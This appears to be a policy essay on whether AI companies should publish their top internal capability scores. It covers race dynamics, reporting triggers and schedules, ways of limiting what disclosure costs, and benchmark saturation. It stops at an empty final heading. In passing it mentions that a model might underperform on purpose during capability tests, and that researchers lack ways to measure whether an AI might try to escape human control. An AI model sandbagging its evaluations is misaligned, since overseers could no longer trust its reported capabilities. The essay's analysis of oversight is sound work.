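Rivals could see from ARC Prize's two scores for o3 that a larger computing budget raised its result by 12 points. Ordinary readers also need this detail to interpret the scores, so a company that leaves it out makes the report less useful to everyone.

Even a score alone can change what a rival does. Suppose matching the result would cost the rival C and be worth V, and the rival thinks there is a probability p that the result is possible at all. It will try if p × V is greater than C. The published score raises p to nearly 1, so it changes the decision only if:

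p × V < C < V

Suppose developing a capability costs $1 billion and success is worth $3 billion. A rival that put its chance of success at 20% would have stayed out, because the expected gain was only $0.6 billion, but it will join in once a published score shows that the capability is achievable. A rival that put its chance at 50% was already trying. The same reasoning applies to an investor deciding whether to fund a competitor. Competitors therefore learn little from a score that everyone expected, but a surprising one may bring in new competitors. Unfortunately, lawmakers and defenders also have the most to learn from surprising scores.

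### Whether published scores make a race worse

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), publishing a score could do harm by making competitors rush. When one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond quickly with their own releases, and they often cut short their planned safety evaluations.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In a simple version, a team's speed is its skill minus its level of safety, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose two teams care only about winning and know that their skills are 0.6 and 0.5. The weaker team has nothing to lose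 by cutting safety to zero, which gives it a speed of 0.5. The leader must then keep its own safety below 0.1 to win, so the chance of disaster is at least 90%. If the leader couldn't see how close the other team was, it might take more care, betting that its lead was larger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that in this model the more capable team always wins. Real research involves luck, so they add a measure of how decisive capability is. For illustration, suppose two teams with capabilities a and b have chances of winning proportional to a^d and b^d, where d is decisiveness. A team that is 10% more capable wins 52% of the time if d is 1, 72% if d is 10, and 99% if d is 50.

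Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck matters a lot in a race, teams have no reason to take risks, whether or not they can see each other's capabilities. When luck matters moderately, the race is more dangerous if each team knows only its own capability, because a team may wrongly believe it is behind and start cutting corners. Public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous only when luck matters very little.

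This result is less reassuring to anyone who accepts the argument about unmatched power. If AI speeds up AI research and small leads quickly become large ones, the more capable company will nearly always win. Secrecy is most worrying in that situation, but according to the model, so is publication. However, the model leaves out regulators, who might use the published information to slow everyone down.

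Rivals may also race harder because they can't see what the leader has. Brinton thinks the delay between internal use and public release intensifies the arms race unnecessarily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so secrecy and racing could each increase the other.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race by putting 338 participants into two-player games. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move 1.5 steps and earn more, but with a growing risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

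The researchers had predicted that players would take fewer chances when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe development, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

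A company might react the same way if a published score showed it was behind, but it might relax if the score showed it was ahead. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because it varied the risk and not what players knew about each other.

Evidence from real companies is weaker still. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading developers regularly publish results and still invest significantly in safety research, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. But the developers might have invested more if they had published less. The effect of a score is also hard to isolate when it comes out with a product, because rivals may be reacting to the product. OpenAI's announcement of o3 would make a better test, since rivals saw the scores months before the product, but a researcher would still need to know what the rivals had already planned.

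Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race nearly as hard as they can whatever they hear. A reader commenting on his essay objected that releasing internal metrics, giving outsiders access to models and letting employees talk would together greatly speed up other developers. Rivals would learn which research directions worked, raise money more easily, and be able to train on the models' answers. The reader also doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

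Most of these gains come from the models and the employees, but a score could still help a rival raise money. Another participant replied that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the public has no source credible enough to rule out hype. The reader who raised the objection put the chance that public pressure would reduce overall safety spending at between 2% and 20%, and thought more transparency would probably increase that spending.

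Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped start the team that became METR, gives the most detailed defense of publishing capability results in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress. He argues that publishing scores mostly informs outsiders, because the people who build the models already have a good sense of what they can do. He also argues that the most enthusiastic developers are already short of computing power and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would do little to speed them up.

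Christiano also argues that faster progress now partly pays for itself, because it uses up easy improvements that companies would otherwise make later. Suppose publication brings progress forward by one day now, and progress is then g days slower later. If a later day is worth v times as much for safety as a day now, the trade is worthwhile when:

g × v > 1

Christiano guessed that g was about 0.5 for improvements to AI agents, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. He thought a later day would be worth about twice as much for technical safety work, so the trade would break even there, and more than twice as much for policy. If g were only 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five times as much to break even.

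The argument about easy improvements is weaker in December 2026 than it was in 2023. Companies now invest so heavily in agents that fewer easy improvements can be left, and the period of very capable models, when Christiano thought time would be most valuable, may already have begun. His point about who learns from a score has held up better. For example, METR's findings on Anthropic's acceleration were news mainly to people outside the company.

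### Hostile states

Publishing internal capability scores could reveal a large American lead, and a foreign government might respond by spending more to catch up or by choosing a particular company to steal from. Kokotajlo accepts that his proposals would let bad actors get information sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm. He expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking anyway. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

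That is a single historical case, and it concerns a state with excellent spies. A criminal group or a smaller state might know much less, so a published hacking score could tell it something new, though it still could not use the model. Proposals that go beyond publishing scores would harm security much more. Planned Obsolescence favors letting everyone see all AI research in principle, but concedes that this would destroy very valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

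Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that in the long run, secrecy harms a country more than it helps against its adversaries. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, he defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. A benchmark score fits that definition far better than a model's weights. But his argument is about competition between societies over decades, so a company worried about the next six months could accept it and still want to keep a particular result secret.

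### Misleading numbers and extra work

Scores can also mislead the public. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and Cotra, in the interview summarized by Mogensen and Stockton, warns that they tend to overstate how much of a job AI can do. A 2025 METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, even though models were already scoring well on coding benchmarks. A later METR trial suggested a speedup, but problems with its method make that result less certain. A headline about a record internal score could therefore cause alarm or a rush of investment that the model's practical usefulness did not justify.

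Withholding results can also mislead people, as it did anyone who judged Anthropic's pace in the autumn of 2026 by its public models alone. Christiano considers underestimation the more dangerous error, because developers and governments that underrate a model will take too few precautions. Readers also have no way to correct for a result they don't know about, as they can for an inflated score if they know how the company ran the test.

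Companies may also object to the extra work. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* supports making safety practices publicly visible while keeping private companies agile. Running the tests should add little work for a large developer, since Anthropic already had results on 212 benchmarks to give METR. Deciding what to publish takes more effort. When METR sent companies its questions about risk, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the redactions then took months. A short, fixed list of scores would leave less to argue about. Reporting could still burden a small developer that doesn't already run the same tests, especially if the benchmarks need expensive computing.

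## When a report would fall due and who would read it

Even a short, fixed list of scores needs a due date and a reader, and five proposals published between 2024 and 2026 try to specify both. Two would have a company report when a model reaches a new level of ability, one would have it report on a set schedule, and two combine a schedule with a triggering event. None would delay the report until a product launch.

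### The trouble with waiting for a release

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (August 2025), Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that tying further requirements to a model's release has large downsides. A release looks like the natural time for them because a company already tests the model and writes a system card then.

Companies hurry to release models, and releases are already complicated. If a launch has to wait for a report, everyone waiting for the launch will press the report's writers to finish quickly, even if the quality suffers. Many of those writers are safety researchers, and such a rush would be a poor use of their time.

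A report due at release would also come late. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from use inside the companies, and by the time a model is released, it has usually been running there for some time and could already have been stolen. If duties apply only at release, people may start to act as though unreleased models were safe.

Some models are never released. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Yet staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. A reporting duty triggered by release would never have applied to Model 2, and it wouldn't apply to the future models that some insiders, according to Mills, would keep internal for good.

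A duty to report when a model is released could make secrecy more attractive, because a company could avoid reporting by not releasing the model. One reader made this point in reply to Greenblatt, and it adds to Patel's reasons for expecting longer delays.

Charnock and colleagues considered a compromise in which each system card would include a section on internal models. This would be convenient for companies, but the section might cover only how internal models helped to build the model on sale, and it would depend on companies continuing to publish system cards. So they preferred a separate, regular report.

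### Reporting when a model reaches a new level

The simplest rule comes from Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 piece for the Foundation for American Innovation. A company would tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the company's own safety plan. It would have to share only the fact that the model has reached the capability, not the method. Lawmakers could impose the rule or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

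In principle, no other rule would warn the public sooner after a test. But the company writes the safety plan, runs the tests and decides what counts as major. Anthropic's scaling policy, for instance, did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview. If a company's plan sets no threshold for hacking, a leap in hacking skill may not count as major. It is also unclear whether a capability is still "novel" when a second company reaches it. Because the duty to report begins with an observation, a company that doesn't run the test has nothing to report.

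Kokotajlo's later essay for the AI Futures Project, from April 2025, proposes a public leaderboard. Once a company's models reached a certain score on certain benchmarks, the company would post its top internal scores on "all capabilities metrics of interest". Kokotajlo wants companies to promise this voluntarily and governments to back it with regulations or executive orders, so that no company could build AGI in secret without breaking a public commitment.

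A leaderboard would tell outsiders much more than a single announcement, and companies with weak models would have no work to do. However, Kokotajlo specifies only "such-and-such score on these benchmarks", so someone still has to choose the benchmarks and the threshold. The threshold matters less than it did in 2025, since the leading companies have probably passed most of the scores anyone would have picked then. He also gives no interval for updates, which is now the more important gap. A company that updated its leaderboard yearly could keep a jump in scores secret for most of the year, whereas updating after every test would reveal it at once.

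### Reporting by the calendar

Greenblatt would rather have companies publish every quarter, whether or not they have released anything. An unreleased model would go into the next quarterly report if it was more than trivially better than the company's public models and staff had used it for longer than some minimum period. The rule could exempt models below a set level of capability and give companies some time before they had to publish. Greenblatt doesn't specify the minimum period, the capability level or the length of the delay.

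Greenblatt considered requiring reports before a model's first internal use, but expected that this would make the rush even worse, that the definitions would become harder as training and internal use grow more complicated, and that companies would resist. The drawback of waiting is that a report on one model has to serve as evidence about the next. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is slow and continuous and a company's precautions would also be enough for the models it might train in the next six months. If progress doubles in speed, precautions meant to last six months have to cover what used to be a year of progress.

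How late a calendar report arrives is easy to work out. Suppose companies report on their models as they stand every T days, a model counts only after m days of use, and preparing the report takes another d days. If a model's first day of use is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle, then:

average wait = m + T/2 + d

Suppose too that the company would announce the model anyway after L days. The chance that the report comes out first is:

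(L − m − d) / T

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table takes L as 42 days, the figure for Mythos Preview, and sets no minimum period of use.

| Interval between reports | Time to prepare | Average wait | Chance of beating the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 45 days | 47% |
| 90 days | 14 days | 59 days | 31% |
| 30 days | None | 15 days | 100% |
| 30 days | 14 days | 29 days | 93% |

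With a six-week lag, a quarterly report would usually arrive after the announcement and a monthly one before it. The quarterly report would still be valuable for models the company never announces.

The real odds could be worse, because a company that knows the reporting dates can start using a model the day after a report is due. A report can also miss a new model without any such planning. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover Mythos Preview, which staff got that same month. If Anthropic had said nothing until its next report three months later, the public would have waited until May to learn about the model.

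Models also improve more in a quarter than they used to. Anthropic's models gained about 3.3 points on the company's capability index every 90 days at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and they gain about 6.4 at the pace METR estimated for autumn 2026. A quarterly report now leaves out nearly as much recent progress as a half-yearly report would have in 2024 and 2025. Greenblatt said in 2025 that reports would have to become more frequent if AI sped up research substantially.

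Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a text written for the research organization RAND and drafted largely by language models. They write that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want several indicators tracked in real time, including results on privately held benchmarks, and they want companies to measure how far AI is automating their own research. But they ask only that companies keep these measurements in a standard format, ready to share if coordination becomes necessary. They expect companies to hesitate to go first, so they suggest joint commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

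Outside testers can report on a regular schedule without a promise from the company, but only on public models. Kinniment and colleagues did this in METR's update for the fourth quarter of 2026.

### Combining an event with a calendar

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark scores at each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The wider report, on how the company uses and controls its internal models, would follow the same pattern, but a significant change in use would trigger it instead of a model update. The public would get a summary, and regulators or independent evaluators would get the details. For now, the proposal would let each company decide which information goes to each audience.

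They see advantages in requiring reports both on a fixed schedule and after major changes. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce because anyone can see when a deadline has passed. Readers learn more from a report after a major change, but someone inside the company has to notice the change and admit that it was major. If changes come often, staff may rush the reports or misdescribe the changes to avoid the work.

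Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that "significant change" needs a more concrete definition. A company could defend either counting Model 2 as a significant change or not. The model was noticeably better than earlier ones at many tasks, but Anthropic said the jump was not like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The rule also gives no deadline for reporting after a major update, so a slow company could end up reporting close to the 90-day limit.

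A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpreting "major". Suppose a company had to report whenever its best internal model had gained three points on an index since the last report. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, that would happen about every six weeks, compared with every eleven or twelve weeks at the earlier pace. Unlike reports on a fixed schedule, these would become more frequent when progress sped up. But the measurement error for a single model can exceed three points, so some reports would come too early and others too late.

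Delaney and colleagues base their trigger on risk. Their reports center on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company works through these questions:

1. Is the internal system riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or learned in a way that makes its goals harder to check? If not, the company has nothing new to report.
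2. Has the new system undermined the existing safety case, or is there no safety case yet? If so, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days. A large change calls for a full report and a smaller one for an update on whatever changed.
3. If the old safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company files a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one.

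The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. An internal model can change almost continuously as engineers retrain it and give it new tools, and no single change may look important enough to report. Delaney and colleagues limit the work by letting companies refer to recent tests instead of repeating them. If staff use several similar models, a report on the riskiest one is enough.

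This is the only one of the five rules with a deadline in days after the event, though the start of the 14 days is only implied. The main weakness is that the company judges whether its own safety case has failed. This is harder to determine than whether a score has gone up, so the company has more room to answer in its own favor. The regulator also might not get a particular score, because benchmark results are only one item on a list of evidence, and companies may omit items.

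### Notice before anyone uses the model

Some proposals would give outsiders notice even earlier. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies share their plans before a large training run begins, including the expected dates, computing power and capability level. Governments and testers could then prepare, and they could check the figures against one another, since a model's likely ability depends partly on the computing and data that go into it. But such a report contains forecasts, and training can produce surprises, so someone would still have to report the scores afterwards.

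annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a waiting period in November. Before staff could use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the company would file a hash of its weights with an auditor and wait, at first for 10 days and perhaps eventually for 90. The wait would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Engineers could go on training the model in the meantime. If the wait also stopped training, companies would have a reason to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for one specific incident.

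A hash tells the auditor nothing about what the model can do, so this is not a substitute for reporting scores. But it would create a dated record that the model existed, which the other proposals lack. Lawmakers could start Delaney and colleagues' 14 days from the filing, for example, and a company could no longer argue about when the clock began. (Patel would use a waiting period differently, by making the company release the model to the public while it waits.)

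### One model under every rule

The table applies each rule to Mythos Preview to illustrate how much these details matter. Anthropic's staff first used an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it 42 days later, on 7 April. The table is based on three assumptions: companies file on the last permitted day, quarterly reports come out on the last day of each calendar quarter, and annawang's waiting period is 10 days.

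| Rule | Who would have learned | When | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at general release | The public | Never for this model; 9 June for its successor, Fable 5 | Whether limited access counts as a release |
| First sight of a major capability (Ball and Kokotajlo) | The public | Open; perhaps on or before 24 February | Whether the safety plan covers the capability; the deadline |
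| Leaderboard after a threshold (AI Futures Project) | The public | Open | The threshold; how often the company updates |
| Quarterly report (Greenblatt) | The public | 31 March, or 30 June if five weeks of use is too short to count | The minimum period of use; any permitted delay |
| Major update or 90 days (Charnock and colleagues) | The public in summary; regulators or evaluators in detail | Between 24 February and 25 May | The deadline after an update |
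| Update within 14 days (Delaney and colleagues) | A regulator | 10 March | The exact start of the 14 days; the date of any public summary |
| Hash before use (annawang) | An auditor | 14 February | When anyone would learn the scores |

The clearest early due date is 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, but only a regulator would have read that report. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's rule, the public would also have learned by 10 March if everyone had agreed that the rule applied and Anthropic had reported at once. A quarterly report on 31 March would have come a week before the announcement but five days after the leak. Under Charnock and colleagues' rule, a company could arguably comply by reporting on 25 May, 48 days after the announcement.

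The last row should be read differently if Anthropic finished that version only on 24 February. The company would then have filed the hash that day, and staff would have had to wait until 6 March to use the model.

An early report might also have described a weaker model, like the early checkpoint that some outside testers used. If the version staff got in February was similar, even accurate scores filed on 10 March would have led the regulator to underestimate the finished model. This is a good reason to follow an early report with a later one, even when the company has no new model to describe.

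### Reducing the cost of disclosure

Companies object to reporting mainly because rivals would read the reports too. Delaying the reports, making them anonymous, publishing only industry totals or filing them confidentially can each make them less useful to rivals, but outsiders lose something different in each case.

A reporting delay helps a company protect its plans and gives its staff more time to decide what to disclose. Belfield notes that companies may treat training dates as commercially sensitive because rivals could use them to guess a release date and try to beat it. Greenblatt thought a delay of a few months would probably be acceptable unless progress had sped up massively. That looks too long for Anthropic now. Public models are only about 2.3 months behind internal ones on average, so scores published three months late would often describe abilities that customers already had.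 The scores would still be useful to historians, but they would give network defenders little warning.

Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that a company could report a capability to the government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which could announce it without naming the company. Defenders could still prepare, and the company would avoid some of the political attention. But Ball and Kokotajlo name only four companies at the frontier of AI research, so a rival among them could rule itself out and narrow the source to three. Anonymity also makes it harder for the public to hold anyone responsible, because the public doesn't know which executives to question.

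A public body could instead combine the companies' scores into an industry average. Suppose three companies score 40, 55 and 85 on a hacking benchmark, and the public sees only the average, 60. The company with 40 can work out that its two rivals have 140 points between them, so at least one must have scored 70 or more. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's score exactly. The average therefore reveals more to rivals, from whom the scores are meant to be hidden, than to the public. It also hides a sudden lead. If only the strongest company's score had changed since the last report, from 55 to 85, the average would have risen by just 10 points.

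Publishing the highest score without saying whose it is would fix that last problem, and is probably the better choice for anyone who wants a warning. But a surprising score could still draw a new rival into the race. Collecting the scores also needs some care, since Belfield warns that competitors who exchange sensitive information privately may raise antitrust concerns, which they can reduce by sharing only what is necessary or by going through a third party or a government.

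Confidential filing gives the most protection against rivals, if the regulator doesn't leak. It is also best for information that would help an attacker. Delaney and colleagues want a separate confidential annex on threats from a company's own employees, because a description of how the company monitors its staff could help a dishonest employee avoid detection. They want regulators to receive reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, with redactions in the public summaries.

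The public loses the ability to judge the evidence. METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, which is better than silent omission, but readers still couldn't weigh the missing evidence themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that private checking has come too early. Auditors need a standard to check claims against, she says, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control and would have to develop one in the open.

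Her argument is strongest for safety cases, which depend on contested judgments. A benchmark score is a narrower claim, and a regulator with the test records could confirm it without public debate. People would instead debate what the score means, such as whether a model that solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks could break into a hospital's computer systems. If the regulator kept the score secret, it would have to answer that question largely alone.

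A company could report to different readers on different dates. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models are related to its public ones, and publish the same information after a short delay. It could release scores the same way. For Mythos Preview, a regulator could have had them on 10 March and the public on 24 March, two weeks before the announcement. Belfield draws a test for such decisions from the commitments that sixteen AI companies made in 2024, under which a company may withhold information from the public only if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. On that test, giving the regulator scores two weeks early is easy to justify, but keeping a bare score secret indefinitely is much harder to defend, since a rival can learn so little from it about how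 to build the model.

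## What a report of top internal scores would contain

A company could meet any of these deadlines and still reveal very little if it could choose which model to test and how much effort to put into getting a high score. A usable rule has to specify both, along with the information to be reported with each score. It also needs benchmarks on which the best models still have room to improve.

### Which models count

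A top internal score is the best result that any model inside a company has reached on a given benchmark under stated conditions. A workable rule would require the company to test the strongest model its staff use for real work, and to report any higher score it already has from another model, even a checkpoint nobody uses. The company wouldn't have to test every checkpoint of every training run, which would cost far too much when each task takes hours.

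Delaney and colleagues define internal use broadly enough to include public models that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. They count a model as new if engineers have retrained it to be much better at agentic work, but not if it has only gained a single tool or a revised system prompt. That is a sensible way to decide when a company must do a new risk assessment. But a single tool can still change a score, so a report of internal scores should list the tools even when they don't make a new model.

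Testing versions without safety training matters most in cybersecurity, where refusals lower the score. Anthropic ran some of its tests of Mythos Preview on a helpful-only version for this reason. A report should likewise give the cybersecurity score of a version without safety training, next to the score of the product customers get.

A company may also have one variant tuned for software and another for research. Each line of the report would then give the highest score any variant achieved and name that variant, so the scores may come from different models. Choosing the best of many variants inflates the score through luck, as it did on Chatbot Arena, but the company can avoid this by choosing the variant on one run and reporting its score from a new run.

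### How hard the company has to try

Results from ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, show how much scores can depend on the test setup. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws, all since repaired, in a component of many web browsers, and measures how far a model gets toward full control of that component. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got full control with 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the standard harness, but one other model did so with 2 flaws in a proprietary harness. The 21 includes every flaw for which at least one of six attempts succeeded, with three attempts in each of two versions of the standard harness.

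A company that wanted a low score could run its model in a weak harness on a small budget. A rule could prevent this by requiring a setup at least as good as the one the company's own staff use for similar work. If engineers routinely give a model ten hours and a team of helper agents, a one-hour test of a single agent doesn't measure what the company has. (A model might also underperform on purpose, which is a problem for whoever checks the scores.)

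More computing often raises a score slightly, so it is hard to say when a company has tried enough. The report could therefore give two results. One would use the same budget in every report, so that readers can compare scores across dates and companies. The other would be the highest score the company reached at any budget, with the cost.

### What has to accompany each number

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

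- the exact model version, when staff first used it, and when the company ran the test
- the harness and tools, and whether safeguards were on
- the number of attempts at each task, and how the score combines them
- the time, tokens or money allowed for each attempt
- any tasks the company dropped or changed
- the error range
- the company's best public score under the same conditions

Few people can interpret an internal score on its own, but comparing it with the public score shows the capability gap. Delaney and colleagues likewise find that much of the evidence about internal models is most informative when compared with evidence about public ones. It would also be useful to include the best public score from any company, since an ability is less surprising if customers can already buy it from a rival.

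The error range should cover the choice of tasks as well as luck in the model's answers. If a benchmark has n tasks, and the model's success rates on them have standard deviation s, then:

standard error ≈ s / √n

With 40 tasks and a standard deviation (s) of 42 percentage points, the standard error is 6.6 points, so the 95% range is about 13 points either way. Repeating the same 40 tasks would reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but would not show how the model would do on 40 different tasks.

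### What earlier reports left out

STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, results, comparison with human performance, and interpretation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares STREAM with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time.

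Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any. None of the reports included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Most individual tests fell well short of the best practice. The best-documented tests in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 11 of 20 for o3.

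The companies also left out different information. On a virology test, Google gave error ranges but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores but no labeled error ranges. Each could therefore improve its reports by including what another company already reports.

The choice of test format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran a version where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommends this second version, but it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated at 59%. A capability report with the same problem would show no gap between two models that a better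 test would separate by nine points.

Regular reports on internal models would need the dates and the best public score in addition to the items in STREAM, which was not designed for such reports. Delaney and colleagues would add a technical annex with the prompts, harness and scoring rules. They also want companies to explain why they omit any evidence, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. METR did this for GPT-5, explaining that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

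### Candidate tests in the three areas

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve exercises from hacking competitions | At or near the maximum for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Saturated |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in real software | 83.1% for Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nearing saturation |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 157 of 898 for Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Ample room in May |
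| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve problems from real software projects | 80.3% for the best model | Near its ceiling, with about 30% of tasks broken |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Complete very long engineering projects | 69.9% for Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Room left |
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning systems | Compared with human experts | Possibly near saturation |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | Complete software tasks of increasing length | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Nearly saturated in March; extended in November |

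In cybersecurity, Cybench can no longer separate the leading models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. ExploitGym is a better candidate because it has far more tasks, and most were still unsolved in May. Mythos Preview had solved 157 of them, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which had solved 15. Anthropic has since produced Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so its best model could probably solve many more now.

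The ExploitGym figures also depend on the grading rule. The score of 157 counts only attacks that used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks when attacks using any flaw are counted, and a defender would care about all of them. Each attempt had a two-hour limit, some of the software's protective features were turned off, and each model ran in its developer's recommended harness. A report would have to keep these conditions fixed or explain any change.

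For software engineering, SWE-Bench Pro is no longer a good choice because the best model's score is so high that it must include passes on at least a third of the benchmark's broken tasks. FrontierSWE v2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 leave more room for improvement, but they have few tasks, so their scores are less precise.

AI research is the hardest area to cover. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro as example entries for a report because forecasters use them to track progress toward autonomous AI. They warn, however, that the strongest models may be close to saturating both. RE-Bench has only seven problems, so one unusual result can noticeably change the average. Chan and colleagues add that most existing tests measure software engineering, not the choice of research ideas.

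METR's update of November 2026 begins to fill this gap with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests are far from saturated, but people have to grade some of them, which is slow and leaves more room for disagreement.

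### How a fixed list wears out

SWE-Bench Pro was close to its ceiling after eight months. A benchmark that saturates this fast would lose most of its value after only two or three quarterly reports.

The S-shaped curve behind the capability index explains why. At an expected score of p, its slope is a × p × (1 − p). On a test with n equally hard tasks, the chance error in the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this error by the slope gives the error in the model's estimated capability:

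error in capability = 1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

The next table uses an invented test with 100 tasks and *a* = 0.1. It converts index points into months at 14 points a year, the rate at which the leading score on Epoch AI's public index has risen since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

| Score | Error in score, in points | Error in capability, in index points | Equivalent months of progress |
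|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |

As a model's score approaches the maximum, the error range shrinks, but the model's capability becomes less certain. A report that gave 98% with a small error range could therefore mislead readers into thinking the capability was known just as precisely.

METR's time-horizon tasks are used to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this wide range to the test being nearly saturated. The range extends much further above the estimate than below it because a test with few very hard tasks can't show how much harder the tasks could get before the model failed.

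### Replacing or combining tests

Replacing a saturated test is the simplest remedy, and researchers can build new tests quickly. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both appeared within seven weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. But scores on a new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones, so the company would need to run the old and new tests on the same models for at least one report. Someone outside the company should choose the replacement, because otherwise the company could drop a test when its results became embarrassing. Harder tests also have problems. METR has few very long tasks, and Cotra points out that the human completion times for them are often estimates.

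A combined index avoids the break in the series because its compilers can add or drop benchmarks without starting a new scale. The index still has a margin of error. How much improvement a point represents is also debatable, because benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but measuring how much better requires further assumptions.

An index can also conceal a jump in one area. A reader who knew only how far Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend would not have known that successes on ExploitGym had risen tenfold. Companies' own indices also aren't interchangeable. OpenAI lists its own among its measures of output in *Research acceleration* (2026). An index would work best as an addition to the scores for the three areas.

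Private test sets stop models from learning the answers in training, but a strong enough model will still saturate them. Readers also find private tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's report for Claude 4 included 33 private questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or only recall. They suggested publishing one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary.

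### Measuring real work

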